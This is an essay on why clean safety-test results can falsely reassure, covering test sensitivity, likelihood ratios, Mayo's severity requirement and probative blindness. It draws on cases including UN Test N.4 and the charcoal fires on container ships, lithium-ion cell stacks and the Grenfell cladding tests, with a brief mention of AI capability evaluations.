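# When a safety test finds nothing: test geometry, stopping rules and false reassurance

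## What a negative safety test does and does not tell you

A safety test puts a material, product or machine under conditions that ought to bring out a particular danger. Often the danger does not appear, either because it is absent or because the test could not show it. The tester may have used too few samples, for example, arranged them badly or stopped too early. The test record looks the same in both cases, so readers need to know how likely the test was to reveal the danger before they can take reassurance from a clean result.

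A gas fitter tests a pipe joint by brushing soapy water over it and looking for bubbles. The *failure mode*, a particular way in which a system can do harm, is gas escaping through the joint. If no bubbles appear, the test has a *negative result*, meaning that it did not show the failure. If the joint is leaking anyway, the result is a *false negative*. *Sensitivity* is the probability that a test shows the failure when the system has it, so if 95 of every 100 leaking joints produce bubbles, the sensitivity is 95%.

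Sensitivity can fall for mundane reasons. *Test geometry* is the size, shape and physical arrangement of the test piece and its surroundings. If the brush reaches only the front of the joint, the fitter will miss a leak at the back. The *stopping rule* is whatever decides when the test ends, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A fitter who always looks for ten seconds will miss a leak that needs a minute to raise a bubble. To check whether the method can detect a leak, the fitter could loosen a spare joint on purpose and brush that one too. The loosened joint is a *positive control*, a case known to have the failure the test is meant to detect.

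A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. A low score may mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers failed to draw it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when testers had limited access or resources.

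### The weight of one clean result

Let q1 be the chance that a test raises an alarm when the hazard is present (its sensitivity) and q0 the chance that it raises one when the hazard is absent (its false-alarm rate). A clean result then has probability 1 − q1 in a hazardous system and 1 − q0 in a safe one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a single negative result:

(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)

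Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this expression to attempts to provoke harmful behaviour from AI models, where each further independent attempt multiplies the odds by the ratio again. Multiplying the odds of the hazard before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 nearly rules the hazard out. Doctors call the same quantity the negative likelihood ratio. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* gives it as one minus sensitivity, divided by specificity (1 − q0), which is the share of people without the disease who test negative.

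Suppose a fitter tests 1,000 old joints, that 200 of them leak (a prior probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25), and that sound joints never bubble. If the test has a sensitivity of 95%, the negative likelihood ratio is 0.05. A joint that doesn't bubble then has odds of leaking of 0.0125, or a probability of about 1.2%. Counting joints gives the same answer, because the test misses 10 leaking joints and passes 800 sound ones, and 10 out of 810 is 1.2%. A less sensitive test leaves a much higher probability of a leak.

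| Sensitivity | Leaking joints that bubble | Leaking joints that pass | Sound joints that pass | Chance that a passed joint leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 190 | 10 | 800 | 1.2% |
| 30% | 60 | 140 | 800 | 14.9% |
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The brush that reaches only the front of each joint might have a sensitivity of 30%. That test finds 60 leaks, which is useful, but a joint that passes is only a little less likely to leak than before. If the fitter forgets to turn the gas on, the sensitivity is zero. All 1,000 joints pass, and the chance that any given joint leaks is still 20%.

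Assuming that sound joints never bubble makes a clean result seem more reassuring than it is. For a given sensitivity, a higher false-alarm rate pushes the ratio (the chance of a clean result from a leaking joint divided by the chance from a sound one) up towards 1. If the fitter brushes so hard that froth forms on nine joints in ten, leaking or not, sensitivity is 90% but the ratio is 0.1/0.1 = 1, so a joint without froth is exactly as suspect as it was before the test. Kaur objects on these grounds to reporting only how often an attack on an AI model succeeds. With a sensitivity (q1) of 90% and a false-alarm rate (q0) of 10%, a clean result would lower a 20% prior to 2.7%. With q0 at 85%, it would lower it only to 14.3%. Kaur adds that testers need a positive control to estimate q1 at all.

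Nor does sensitivity belong to an instrument once and for all. PCR tests for the virus behind COVID-19 rarely raise a false alarm, but Wikramaratna, Paton and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the false-negative test probability of SARS-CoV-2 by RT-PCR*, found that swabs from the throat were less likely to pick up an infection than swabs from the passage behind the nose. Timing matters as well. *Insight into the practical performance of RT-PCR testing for SARS-CoV-2* puts the false-negative rate at 34% on the day symptoms begin and 11% four days later. Five days *before* symptoms the estimate is 100%, meaning that the swab could not show the infection at all. (That last figure is shaky, since only seven of the 60 patients had their first test before symptoms.)

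If a test has no false alarms, a negative result changes a prior probability p to Ep/(1 − (1 − E)p), where E is the false-negative rate. *Quantifying SARS‐CoV‐2 Infection Risk Within the Google/Apple Exposure Notification Framework* uses this formula to work out when people can leave quarantine early. With a prior of 20% and the three PCR false-negative rates, the chance of infection after a negative swab is 2.7% if the swab is taken four days after symptoms begin, 7.8% on the first day of symptoms, and still 20% five days before them.

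All of these figures depend on the prior, and when faults are rare, even a worthless test can seem reassuring. If only 2% of the joints leak and the fitter leaves the gas off during the test, each joint is 98% likely to be sound afterwards, just as it was before.

### Mayo's severity requirement

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, distinguishes how probable a claim is from how well it has been tested, and bases her account of evidence on the latter. Her minimal severity requirement is that data do not support a claim if the method was practically guaranteed to agree with the claim and had little or no capability of finding its flaws, a case she calls "bad evidence, no test". The positive form is stricter. A passing result is evidence for a claim to the extent that the test was highly capable of finding flaws and found few or none.

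Her example of the first is a set of clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010. Over 100 patients signed up for the trials, which relied on a model that supposedly predicted which chemotherapy would suit which tumour. Researchers normally check such a model on samples they held back while building it. A student working on the project objected that the developers had kept only the samples that fitted best and thrown out over half of the originals. With samples chosen that way, the model was almost certain to pass. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the data used to build the model separate from the data used to test it, the model predicted no better than chance.

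Mayo illustrates the second with her bathroom scales. She weighs herself on three scales before and after a trip to Britain, and all three show a gain of about four pounds. She also weighs three copies of her one-pound book before and after, and every scale registers them correctly. She argues that it would be a preposterous coincidence if scales that got the books right all went wrong only on objects of unknown weight. The books are a positive control. The inference from them assumes that the scales work the same way for a person as for a book, which is a safe assumption about bathroom scales but less safe about some other tests.

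Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, requires that the claim agree with the data and that, with high probability, it would not have passed so well if it were false. She takes the word "severity" from Karl Popper, who in her view never worked the idea out adequately. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* quotes her 1996 formulation, in which a passing result is a severe test of a claim just to the extent that such a result would be very improbable if the claim were false. For the claim "this joint does not leak", the result that must be improbable is a pass on a leaking joint, which has probability 1 − q1. The frothing brush, which has high sensitivity but gives the fitter no information, fails the first condition, at least if agreement requires that the result be more probable when the claim is true than when it is false.

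For one test of one well-defined hazard, severity and the likelihood ratio lead to the same conclusion. The ratio is never below 1 − q1, so only a sensitive test can produce a small one. Mayo nevertheless has two objections to using likelihood ratios (which statisticians call Bayes factors in this role) as a complete account of evidence, and both are relevant to safety work.

Statisticians have disagreed for decades about whether a tester's stopping rule affects how much a clean result is worth. Suppose one tester planned a single trial, another planned to continue until a trial came up clean, and both stopped after one clean trial. Their data are identical, so the likelihood ratio is too. Mayo holds that the second result is worth less because the procedure was far less able to expose a flaw. Her opponents reply that once the data are in, the likelihoods contain all the evidence. But even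 they object to a record that leaves out failed trials, which is the more common problem in practice.

The other objection is that the two hypotheses in the ratio may not cover all the possibilities. I think this one is harder to dismiss in safety testing.

In Mayo's example, someone sees one white swan and compares "90% of swans are white" with "all swans are black". The likelihood ratio favours the first claim infinitely, since a white swan is impossible under the second, yet one bird barely tests the 90% figure. A fitter can make the same mistake when a joint shows no bubbles. If the brush catches 99% of fast leaks and 10% of slow ones, the likelihood ratio against no leak is 0.01 for a fast leak, which is excellent evidence that there isn't one, but 0.9 for a slow leak. A fitter who then writes "no leak" on the certificate treats slow leaks as if the test had ruled them out equally well.

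### Probative blindness

Insevere tests would do less damage if people recognised them as such. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, looked at how organisations come to believe them. They call a safety activity probatively blind if it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". The term applies only if someone carried out a specific activity, people intended or believed it to provide new information about safety, and the organisation's beliefs did not change. This excludes a poster campaign, which nobody expects to reveal anything, and an inspection that never took place.

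The condition about unchanged beliefs is a little awkward, because a good test of a safe product also leaves everyone believing what they believed before. Rae and Alexander avoid this problem by counting only activities relevant to the cause of an actual accident, where hindsight shows that there was something to find. They examined the official inquiries into four disasters or near-disasters.

In January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked at Boston's airport, and nine days later another failed in flight and forced an emergency landing. Both times a short circuit in one cell had spread to its neighbours. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had tested for this in November 2006 by driving a steel nail through a cell. From that one documented test it concluded that a short circuit would stay within its cell and start no fire, although the test used a development unit and did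 not run at the battery's maximum operating temperature. GS Yuasa also put every finished battery through a CT scanner to look for debris and wrinkled windings, and rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators later found that neither defect was visible at the scanner's resolution settings. Thales used GS Yuasa's conclusion in its risk analysis, Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. Much of the four organisations' confidence therefore rested on a single nail test and the good record of some 14,000 similar cells already in service.

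On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, the test did show the failure, but the crew explained it away. On 20 April 2010 they needed to know whether a cement barrier was keeping oil and gas out of the well. They tried to bring the pressure in the drill pipe down to zero, where it should have stayed if the barrier was sound. On three attempts it rose. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which pressure from outside squeezed the pipe, and repeated the test on a smaller pipe called the kill line. Pressure there stayed low, and they took that as a pass even though pressure in the drill pipe remained high throughout. The well blew out and eleven people died. In a case like this, q1 has to describe the whole procedure, including the verdict, because even a gauge that responds to every leak is of little use if people keep testing until they get a reading they can accept.

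Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, NASA had several times reviewed the danger of insulating foam breaking off the fuel tank. Briefing slides and a report for the preceding mission gave a 99% chance that no foam would come off the relevant area. The calculation left out several known losses, and it counted flights with no recorded loss as flights without one, though on many of them nobody had observed the area. Accident investigators later estimated a 10% chance that foam would come off. When foam did strike Columbia's wing, engineers ran a model that predicted dangerous damage, but they judged the model too conservative and reported the damage as acceptable. Their doubts about this faded as the analysis passed up to the mission managers.

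The Australian case involved no physical test. Four people died between October 2009 and February 2010 while installing insulation under a government scheme, two of them electrocuted when they used metal staples with foil insulation. Industry representatives had told officials about similar deaths in New Zealand in February 2009. Risk workshops followed, but the resulting April risk register omitted training, competence and workplace safety, so officials seem to have known less after the risk assessment than before it. Auditors then checked fewer than 1% of the early installations, mostly on paper and mostly for fraud.

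Rae and Alexander cautiously hypothesize that seven conditions lead to such results. One is a strong prior belief in safety, as on the Deepwater Horizon, where the crew held a ceremony on the day of the blowout to mark seven years without a lost-time injury. The others are a shift of attention from safety to compliance, a definition of success as finding no problems, a strong desire for certainty, a shortage of skill, a gap between safety staff and the people who design or run the system, and a lack of time or money to fix the problems found. Rae and Alexander chose accidents with long inquiry reports and did not compare them with projects that ended well, so their study cannot show how common probative blindness is or whether these conditions are any rarer where nothing goes wrong. To find out, they propose studying ordinary safety work and asking how often it leads anyone to change a design.

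## Samples too small to show the failure

GS Yuasa drove its nail through a single battery cell, the smallest possible sample. Some dangers exist only above a certain amount of material, and for those the size of the sample matters more than anything else about the test. One such danger is self-heating. Charcoal, coal and wood pellets react slowly with oxygen in the air and give off a little heat. A bucketful stays cool, but several tonnes in the same warm air can heat up over days or weeks until they catch fire without a spark.

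### Why size decides self-ignition

A pile produces heat throughout its volume and loses it only through its surface. A cube with sides of 10 cm has 60 m² of surface for every cubic metre of material, while a cube with sides of 3 m has only 2 m². The larger cube therefore has a thirtieth as much surface per kilogram to lose heat through, and heat from its centre has to travel thirty times as far.

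The reaction also speeds up as the material warms. In a small or cool pile, the centre warms by a few degrees, then settles at the temperature where heat escapes as fast as the reaction produces it. In a larger or hotter pile, the reaction produces heat faster than the pile loses it at every temperature the centre reaches, so the centre keeps getting hotter. Engineers call this thermal runaway. The *critical ambient temperature* is the surrounding temperature above which a pile of a given size runs away. ISO's *Solid biofuels* (2020), a technical specification on testing fuel pellets, warns that a laboratory sample has a much higher critical temperature than a large store of the same material, because it has much more surface for its volume.

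The Soviet physicist David Frank-Kamenetskii worked out how size and temperature trade off. His theory reduces the pile to one number, δ:

δ = (r²/T²) · exp(M − P/T)

For a cube, r is half the length of a side, in metres. T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), and exp is the exponential function. P is E/R, where R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and E is the *activation energy*, a measure of how strongly the reaction's speed depends on temperature. M combines the material's other properties and equals ln(EρQA/Rλ), where ρ is the bulk density, Q is the heat a kilogram gives off when it reacts, A is a constant for the reaction's underlying speed, and λ is the thermal conductivity.

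Roughly, δ compares how fast the pile makes heat with how fast it conducts heat away. A cube goes into thermal runaway when δ is above about 2.52. The limit depends on the shape, and for a layer much wider than it is deep, it is about 0.88, with r as half the depth.

Doubling the side of a cube quadruples δ, and so does a large enough rise in temperature. A small cube in a hot oven can therefore have the same δ as a large one in a warm ship's hold, which makes small-scale testing possible. But the tester has to know how much hotter the small cube must be to match the large one, and that depends on E.

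The theory assumes that the pile's surface stays at the temperature of the surroundings, that oxygen never runs short and that a single reaction produces all the heat. The middle of a tightly packed pile may well run short of oxygen, in which case the theory overestimates the danger. Assuming a single reaction can make it underestimate the danger.

### UN Test N.4 and its hidden assumption

Testing a 3 m cube of every cargo to see whether it burns would be impractical, so regulators rely on heating a small sample in an oven. Under Test N.4 in the United Nations' *Manual of Tests and Criteria*, a laboratory fills a 100 mm cube of fine steel mesh with the material and hangs it in an oven at 140 °C for 24 hours, with a thermocouple at its centre. The material fails if it ignites or if its centre gets more than 60 °C hotter than the oven. If it passes, the laboratory doesn't need to test it further,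 and the material does not count as self-heating cargo (Division 4.2 in the UN's system of dangerous goods).

The test is run at 140 °C, hotter than any ship's hold, to make up for the small size of the sample. *Charcoal cargo fire on the container vessels MSC KATRINA* (2018), by Germany's Federal Bureau of Maritime Casualty Investigation (BSU), quotes the Manual's basis for its criteria, which is charcoal that self-ignites at 50 °C as a cube of 27 m³. Materials with a higher ignition temperature at that size should not be classified in Division 4.2. If one litre of a material passes at 140 °C, a cube of it with 3 m sides should therefore be safe at 50 °C.

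The formula shows when that holds. Take a material that only just passes, so that 140 °C is exactly the critical temperature of the 100 mm cube, and suppose that 50 °C is exactly the critical temperature of the 27 m³ cube. Both cubes then have a δ of 2.52. M is the same for both, since the material is the same, and it cancels. Taking logarithms leaves

P · (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 2 ln(r₂/r₁) + 2 ln(T₁/T₂)

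The small cube has r₁ = 0.05 m and T₁ = 413.15 K, and the large one has r₂ = 1.5 m and T₂ = 323.15 K. The right-hand side is 6.80 + 0.49 = 7.29, and the bracket on the left is 0.000674. P is therefore about 10,820 K, and multiplying by R gives an activation energy of about 90 kJ/mol.

So the test gives the promised assurance about a borderline material only if the material's activation energy is at least about 90 kJ/mol. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 60 kJ/mol. P is then 7,217 K and the left-hand side is 4.86. Subtracting 0.49 leaves 4.37 for 2 ln(r₂/r₁), so the large cube can be only 8.9 times as wide as the small one, which gives it sides of 89 cm and a volume of about 0.7 m³. A pass in the same oven then covers less than a thirtieth of the intended volume.

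This is because a reaction with a low activation energy slows down less as it cools. Between 140 °C and 50 °C, a reaction with an activation energy of 90 kJ/mol slows by a factor of almost 1,500. At 60 kJ/mol it slows by a factor of only 130, so the material keeps producing heat at temperatures where, by the test's logic, it should be almost inert. Every material in the following table just passes N.4.

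| Activation energy (kJ/mol) | Largest cube that is safe at 50 °C | Critical temperature of a 27 m³ cube |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 m³ | 58 °C |
| 90 | 27 m³ | 50 °C |
| 80 | 8 m³ | 41 °C |
| 70 | 2.4 m³ | 30 °C |
| 60 | 0.7 m³ | 16 °C |

The laboratory would have to run the oven at about 218 °C to give the intended assurance about a material with an activation energy of 60 kJ/mol.

The Manual's exemptions for small packages rest on the same assumption. A material that fails at 140 °C but passes at 120 °C is exempt from classification in packages of up to 3 m³, and one that fails at 120 °C but passes at 100 °C is exempt in packages of up to 450 litres. Both exemptions require that a 25 mm cube passes at 140 °C. Calculating back from 50 °C as before gives activation energies of about 86 and 87 kJ/mol for these limits.

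Some real materials are very close to the boundary between passing and failing. Wang, Bakken and Dahlbom (2026), in *Characterization properties of biocarbon pellets for safe transportation and storage*, put bamboo charcoal pellets through a slightly modified N.4 test at several oven temperatures. At 140 °C the centre of the sample rose a little above 150 °C and then cooled back to the oven temperature, which is a clear pass. At 145 °C it rose slowly to about 170 °C and then climbed to 250 °C within some 20 minutes. The critical temperature of the one-litre cube was therefore between 140 and 145 °C, and whether a 27 m³ heap of these pellets would be safe at 50 °C depends almost entirely on their activation energy.

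Dahlbom and colleagues (2026) measured activation energies in a commercial biocoal, a charcoal-like material that metal producers use in place of fossil coal. They used several methods, including calorimetry, which directly measures the heat a sample gives off. The activation energy varied considerably with temperature and with how far the reaction had gone, and in the range that matters for self-heating it was substantially lower than the 87–90 kJ/mol that N.4 assumes. The biocoal passed N.4, but both Frank-Kamenetskii theory and a numerical model predicted that a container-sized volume would undergo thermal runaway at 50 °C. Dahlbom and colleagues therefore describe the pass as a false negative. Their conclusion rests on calculations rather than an observed container fire, but those calculations use activation energies measured on the biocoal itself, whereas N.4 uses an assumed value.

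Oven tests can also miss a reaction with a low activation energy. When two reactions heat the same material, the one with the higher activation energy dominates at high temperatures, so a hot test mostly measures that one. In a warm hold, that reaction has almost stopped, while the one with the lower activation energy continues. ISO therefore warns that extrapolating from hot tests may not be conservative. Researchers using calorimeters at low temperatures had already found that a few kinds of wood pellet reacted faster than the hot tests implied.

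ISO goes further and calls N.4 unsuitable as a general test for fuel pellets, partly because its criteria assume the reaction kinetics of coal. Wood pellets in a one-litre basket always have a critical temperature above 140 °C, so they always pass. If the pellets most likely to self-heat pass as often as the least likely, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help distinguish them.

### The fires on the MSC Katrina and the Ludwigshafen Express

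In the early hours of 20 November 2015, the container ship MSC Katrina was entering the Elbe estuary on its way to Hamburg when a smoke detector went off in one of its holds. One container in a stack of seven, all carrying loose charcoal from Borneo, was on fire, and parts of its wall had reached 141 °C. Firefighters abseiled down the stack, punched a water lance through the wall and flooded the container.

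Three months later, in the Red Sea, a sailor on the Ludwigshafen Express saw smoke coming from a container on deck. It was one of eight on board carrying charcoal, again from Borneo and for the same French buyer. The crew flooded the container, opened it and washed the glowing charcoal overboard. When the ship reached Le Havre, a second container was burning in a different part of the deck, and the crane operator dipped it in the harbour on its way ashore. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

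Neither ship carried the charcoal as dangerous goods. The International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code (IMDG Code) exempted charcoal that had passed N.4, and both shipments came with certificates from an Indonesian laboratory. The crew of the Ludwigshafen Express did not know they had charcoal on board, because the carrier that booked the space had described it as general cargo.

Hamburg's water police refused to accept the MSC Katrina's certificate because nothing in it linked it to these containers. An inspector filled four plastic buckets with charcoal from one of the six containers that had not burned, and a German laboratory ran N.4 on it. The centre of the sample got 6 °C hotter than the oven, a tenth of the permitted rise. BSU then hired a second expert, Gerhard Krause, who repeated the test and got the same result. The charcoal would also have met the stricter rule for solid cargo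 shipped in bulk, which requires further testing only if the temperature rises by 10 °C or more.

Krause also tested a one-litre cube in an oven at 170 °C, where it warmed to 193 °C but did not ignite. He then heated a smaller sample, 125 cm³, to 140 °C and made the oven follow the temperature at the sample's centre, so that the sample lost almost no heat, as in the middle of a very large pile. Charcoal that had gained 6 °C in the standard test reached about 620 °C.

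From these measurements, Krause calculated that a 27 m³ cube of the charcoal would have a critical temperature of 41 °C. This is below the Manual's criterion of 50 °C, so the charcoal was dangerous by the standard N.4 is meant to apply, even though it had passed N.4 twice.

His figures for heat production suggest why. A full container would give off about 28 watts at 25 °C and 183 watts at 50 °C, an increase that corresponds to an activation energy of about 60 kJ/mol. (His estimates of how long the charcoal would take to ignite suggest a value nearer 70, still well short of 90.) With 60 kJ/mol and a critical temperature of 41 °C at 27 m³, the formula gives a critical temperature of about 197 °C for the 100 mm cube. The charcoal could therefore pass N.4 with more than 50 degrees to spare and still be unsafe in bulk.

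This calculation is more weakly linked to the actual fire, because the load in each container was about 12 m long, 2.35 m wide and 1.9 m deep. A long, shallow load loses heat more easily than a cube of the same volume, unless hot neighbouring containers prevent it. Krause therefore also simulated the container, using the outside temperatures along the route. In the simulation the charcoal went into thermal runaway after 52 days, and BSU considered this result confirmed because the whole journey had lasted 52 days.

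That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Workers at the port of Surabaya had emptied the charcoal from its first containers and loaded it into others, so the pile that burned had been together for only 44 days. Krause also had to assume a starting temperature of 45 °C, although the shipper put the air temperature in southern Borneo at about 37 °C and nobody had recorded temperatures in the hold. In a second simulation, he started the charcoal at 40 °C with a hot spot at 60 °C, and it ignited after 40 days. The simulations make self-heating a plausible cause, but their inputs were so uncertain that they could have produced a wide range of dates.

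BSU found five other fires between 2011 and 2015 in charcoal that carriers had not treated as dangerous. Later testing confirmed that the charcoal in one of them, on the Santa Rosa in 2014, passed N.4. A list of fires cannot show how often a pass is wrong, because it leaves out the containers that arrived safely, such as seven more from the Ludwigshafen Express shipment that travelled to Le Havre on another ship.

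### Wrong test or wrong certificates?

Other investigators have blamed unreliable certificates. Mercurio (2022), in *Fires involving containerised cargoes of charcoal*, draws on fires investigated by the forensic firm Burgoynes, many of them in charcoal tablets for water pipes. Some of the cargoes had certificates saying that a sample had passed N.4. When the firm took samples from the affected containers and repeated the test, the samples failed. In those cases N.4 could detect the hazard, but the certificate was unreliable, perhaps because it belonged to a different batch. Other shippers had avoided the question of certification by calling their charcoal "hookah accessories" or something similar, usually with no certificate.

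This explanation fits poorly with the MSC Katrina. The Indonesian certificate was suspect, but the charcoal also passed N.4 in two German laboratories. Their sample came from a neighbouring container, as investigators had ruled out testing the burnt one, whose contents the fire service had soaked. The shipper later claimed that this shipment was finer and drier than usual, and charcoal can also vary within a single load, so the sample may not have matched what burned. But Krause's finding does not depend on what was in the burnt container. The same buckets of charcoal passed the test and, by his calculation, failed the criterion behind it. Defending N.4 here would require showing that his calculation was wrong.

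Burgoynes' retests do not prove that every original certificate was false. Charcoal that has been through a fire may not react as it did when it was loaded. Laboratories have also disagreed about the same material in hot-storage tests, and ISO lists differences in ventilation, oven size and baskets among the likely reasons. The UN Manual does not specify how densely to pack the sample. Two careful laboratories could easily reach opposite verdicts on a material like the bamboo pellets, which passed at 140 °C and ran away at 145 °C.

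Some charcoal would probably have failed N.4 if anyone had tested it properly, and some probably passes the test but can still ignite in a container. A carrier cannot tell from a certificate which kind it has.

In 2018 BSU recommended that Germany's transport ministry press the International Maritime Organization to amend the IMDG Code so that charcoal outside Division 4.2 would not ignite at sea. The organization has since removed the exemption for charcoal. *Updated IMDG Code Requirements for the Carriage of Charcoal* (Mercurio, 2025) describes the new rule, Special Provision 978, which became mandatory on 1 January 2026. Shippers may no longer use N.4 to exempt charcoal and must declare all of it as dangerous goods. Unless a national authority approves an alternative, they must also leave it in the open air under cover for at least 14 days before packing, or treat it with steam, cool it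 and pack it under an inert gas. It must be no hotter than 40 °C on the day of packing.

The rule also limits the size of the pile. Shippers must leave 30 cm of free space under the container's roof and either stack the packages no higher than 1.5 m or divide them into blocks of at most 16 m³ with 15 cm gaps between them. In Frank-Kamenetskii's theory these two options are almost equivalent, because a wide layer 1.5 m deep has the same critical temperature as a cube of about 16 m³. Neither is a large change from the MSC Katrina's load. For a material with an activation energy of 60 kJ/mol, reducing the depth from 1.9 m to 1.5 m raises the critical temperature by at most 7 °C, so the weathering and the limit on packing temperature have to provide much of the protection.

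Under the change, neither a misleading test pass nor a false certificate can exempt charcoal. The change doesn't address containers of charcoal labelled as something else, which is one reason Mercurio expects fires to continue. BSU also wanted a revised test procedure for every substance prone to self-heating, but Special Provision 978 covers only carbon made from plant or animal material. Other cargoes can still qualify for an exemption if a one-litre sample passes an oven test.

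### Stacks of lithium-ion cells

Detonation also has a size threshold, so a small sample may not detonate even if a larger quantity of the same material would.

Lithium-ion cells self-heat differently from charcoal, because they contain the reactants for their heat-producing reactions and need no outside oxygen to start them, but size has a similar effect. He, Restuccia and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Study of Self-heating Ignition of Lithium-Ion Batteries During Storage*, placed stacks of one to four partly charged cells in an oven, with nothing connected to them, and looked for the lowest oven temperature at which each stack would go into thermal runaway. It was 165.5 °C for a single cell and 153 °C for four. A test at 160 °C would therefore pass a single cell, even though a stack of four would ignite at that temperature.

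He and colleagues fitted Frank-Kamenetskii's theory to these results and estimated that a large enough collection of cells could self-ignite at ordinary storage temperatures. That is a bold extrapolation from four cells at more than 150 °C. It has the same weakness as N.4, because the reactions that dominate in a hot oven may not be the ones that matter in a warehouse, and the error could go in either direction. But the measured drop of 12.5 °C between one cell and four needs no extrapolation, and it shows that a temperature at which a single cell is stable may not be safe for a pallet of them.

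## Test pieces unlike the thing in use

Even a full-sized test piece can differ from the product in its mounting, history or exact composition. Anyone who relies on the test assumes either that the difference doesn't matter or that it makes the test piece more likely to fail than the product. Manufacturers wrongly made that assumption about cladding panels in London, the cabin of an early jet airliner and the fertilizer in a German silo, although only some of them had reason to know it was wrong.

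### One cladding panel, riveted or folded

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, spread to the outside walls and killed 72 people. Contractors had recently fitted the tower with a rainscreen, an outer skin of panels that keeps the weather off the insulation behind it. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), a volume of the official report, identifies these panels as the main reason the flames spread so fast. Each panel had 3 mm of polyethylene, a plastic that melts easily and burns fiercely, between two 0.5 mm sheets of aluminium. In 2007 an industry consultant compared 5,000 m² of such cladding to a truck carrying 19,000 litres of oil, in a talk that the manufacturer's marketing manager attended.

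The manufacturer, Arconic, sold the material as flat sheets under the name Reynobond 55 PE. Specialist firms then prepared it for one of two fixing systems. In one, they cut flat panels and riveted them to a frame. In the other, which was used on Grenfell Tower, they cut grooves in the sheet, folded its edges back to make a shallow tray called a cassette, and hung the tray on hidden rails.

In the European *single burning item* test, a laboratory mounts the product in a corner 1.5 m high, fixing it as builders would. It lights a gas burner at the foot of the corner and measures how much heat the product gives off. It burns at least three specimens and averages the results, which help place the product in a class from A1 (the best) to F. Government guidance in England accepted Class B for the outer surface of buildings over 18 m high.

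On 2 December 2004 the French building laboratory CSTB ran this test on Reynobond 55 PE in both riveted and cassette form. The riveted panels reached Class B. CSTB stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the heat output had passed 400 kW, more than ten times the burner's own output. Its report, issued the following month, gave the cassettes no class but described the result as an indication of how the product would behave in a fire.

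Both specimens were made from the same kind of sheet, so the difference came from how they were folded and fixed. The grooves expose more of the core, and the folded edges form ledges where molten polyethylene can collect. A cassette also has no rivets to hold its skins in place, so it warps more easily and exposes its core to the flames.

Before the test, Arconic's staff had reasonably expected cassettes to do better than riveted panels, because cassettes have fewer exposed edges. Testers often save money by testing only the worst case and applying a pass to the milder ones. Claude Wehrle, of Arconic's technical sales support team, told a customer in July 2010 that the company had done this, with riveted panels as the worst case. But Arconic's one cassette test had shown that cassettes did worse, so a pass for riveted panels could not be applied to them. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded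 that Wehrle knew his statement was false, and Arconic's president, Claude Schmidt, accepted that Wehrle had lied to the customer.

CSTB's later tests followed the same pattern.

| Year | Riveted panels | Cassettes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Class B | Stopped early, no class |
| 2010–2011 | Class B | Stopped early, then Class E on a small-flame test |
| 2013 | Class C | Stopped early, Class E |
| 2014 | Class C | Class E, in a reissued report |
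| 2015 | Class C | Class E |

(For most of 2014 Arconic certified both forms as Class E, before CSTB classified them separately again that December.)

After the burner test failed in 2011, CSTB put a small flame to a small, flat piece of the panel, which performed well enough for the lower Class E. The official rating of the folded cassettes therefore came from a test on an unfolded piece.

Mounting also affected the riveted panels. The specimens that reached Class B in 2004 and 2010 had a 50 mm air gap behind them, and the 2010 specimen also had a fire-resistant backing board. Later tests used a more realistic gap of 20 mm, and the panels reached only Class C. Nobody has established how much the gap contributed, but in 2016 Wehrle wrote to colleagues that Arconic had obtained its Class B by "arranging" the system to pass. The Inquiry could not find out what he meant, but judged it more likely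 than not that the 2004 specimen was unrepresentative.

### Why a surface test could pass the panel

English guidance also accepted an older British rating, Class 0, which is based on two tests that heat the face of a small specimen. BS 476 Part 6 measures how much heat the specimen adds to the fire, and Part 7 measures how far flame spreads across its surface.

The face of a Reynobond panel is aluminium, which hardly burns and shields the polyethylene core from a small source of heat. A building fire, which is larger and lasts longer, can buckle or melt the aluminium, and the polyethylene then runs out and burns. A small surface test doesn't do this, so it almost never detects that the core can burn. In 2001 the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a British testing body, fire-tested a full-scale wall of polyethylene-cored panels for the government. The panels burned violently despite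 their Class 0 rating.

No laboratory ever ran the Class 0 tests on Reynobond 55 PE. An earlier panel with the same thickness of plastic and metal, Reynobond 160 PE, had met the standard in 1997, and a panel with thinner skins did so in 2006. The Inquiry thought a product that reached only Class E was unlikely to have passed. The results for the two related panels suggest that it might have, but even a pass would have been weak evidence about the core.

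Arconic nevertheless obtained a certificate in January 2008 from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), whose approval builders relied on. According to the certificate, which covered both riveted panels and cassettes, the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". The fire evidence Arconic had given the BBA consisted of the European test on riveted panels, tests on a version with a fire-retardant core and, for the back of the panel, a test on solid aluminium sheet. None of these tests used the product later installed on Grenfell Tower, a cassette with an ordinary polyethylene core.

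### Limits of the test and concealment

CSTB stated that Class B applied only to riveted panels, and the laboratory that ran the 1997 Class 0 tests stated that its results applied only to the specimens it had burned. A test with a narrow scope is honest if the people who ran it describe the scope and the people who use the result keep to it.

The BBA departed from this when it chose to assess the sheet as it left the factory, although builders never used it in that form and the European burner test could not be run on it. One of its project managers told the Inquiry that he therefore considered the fixing method irrelevant. While the certificate was in force, nobody at the BBA was an expert in how materials react to fire.

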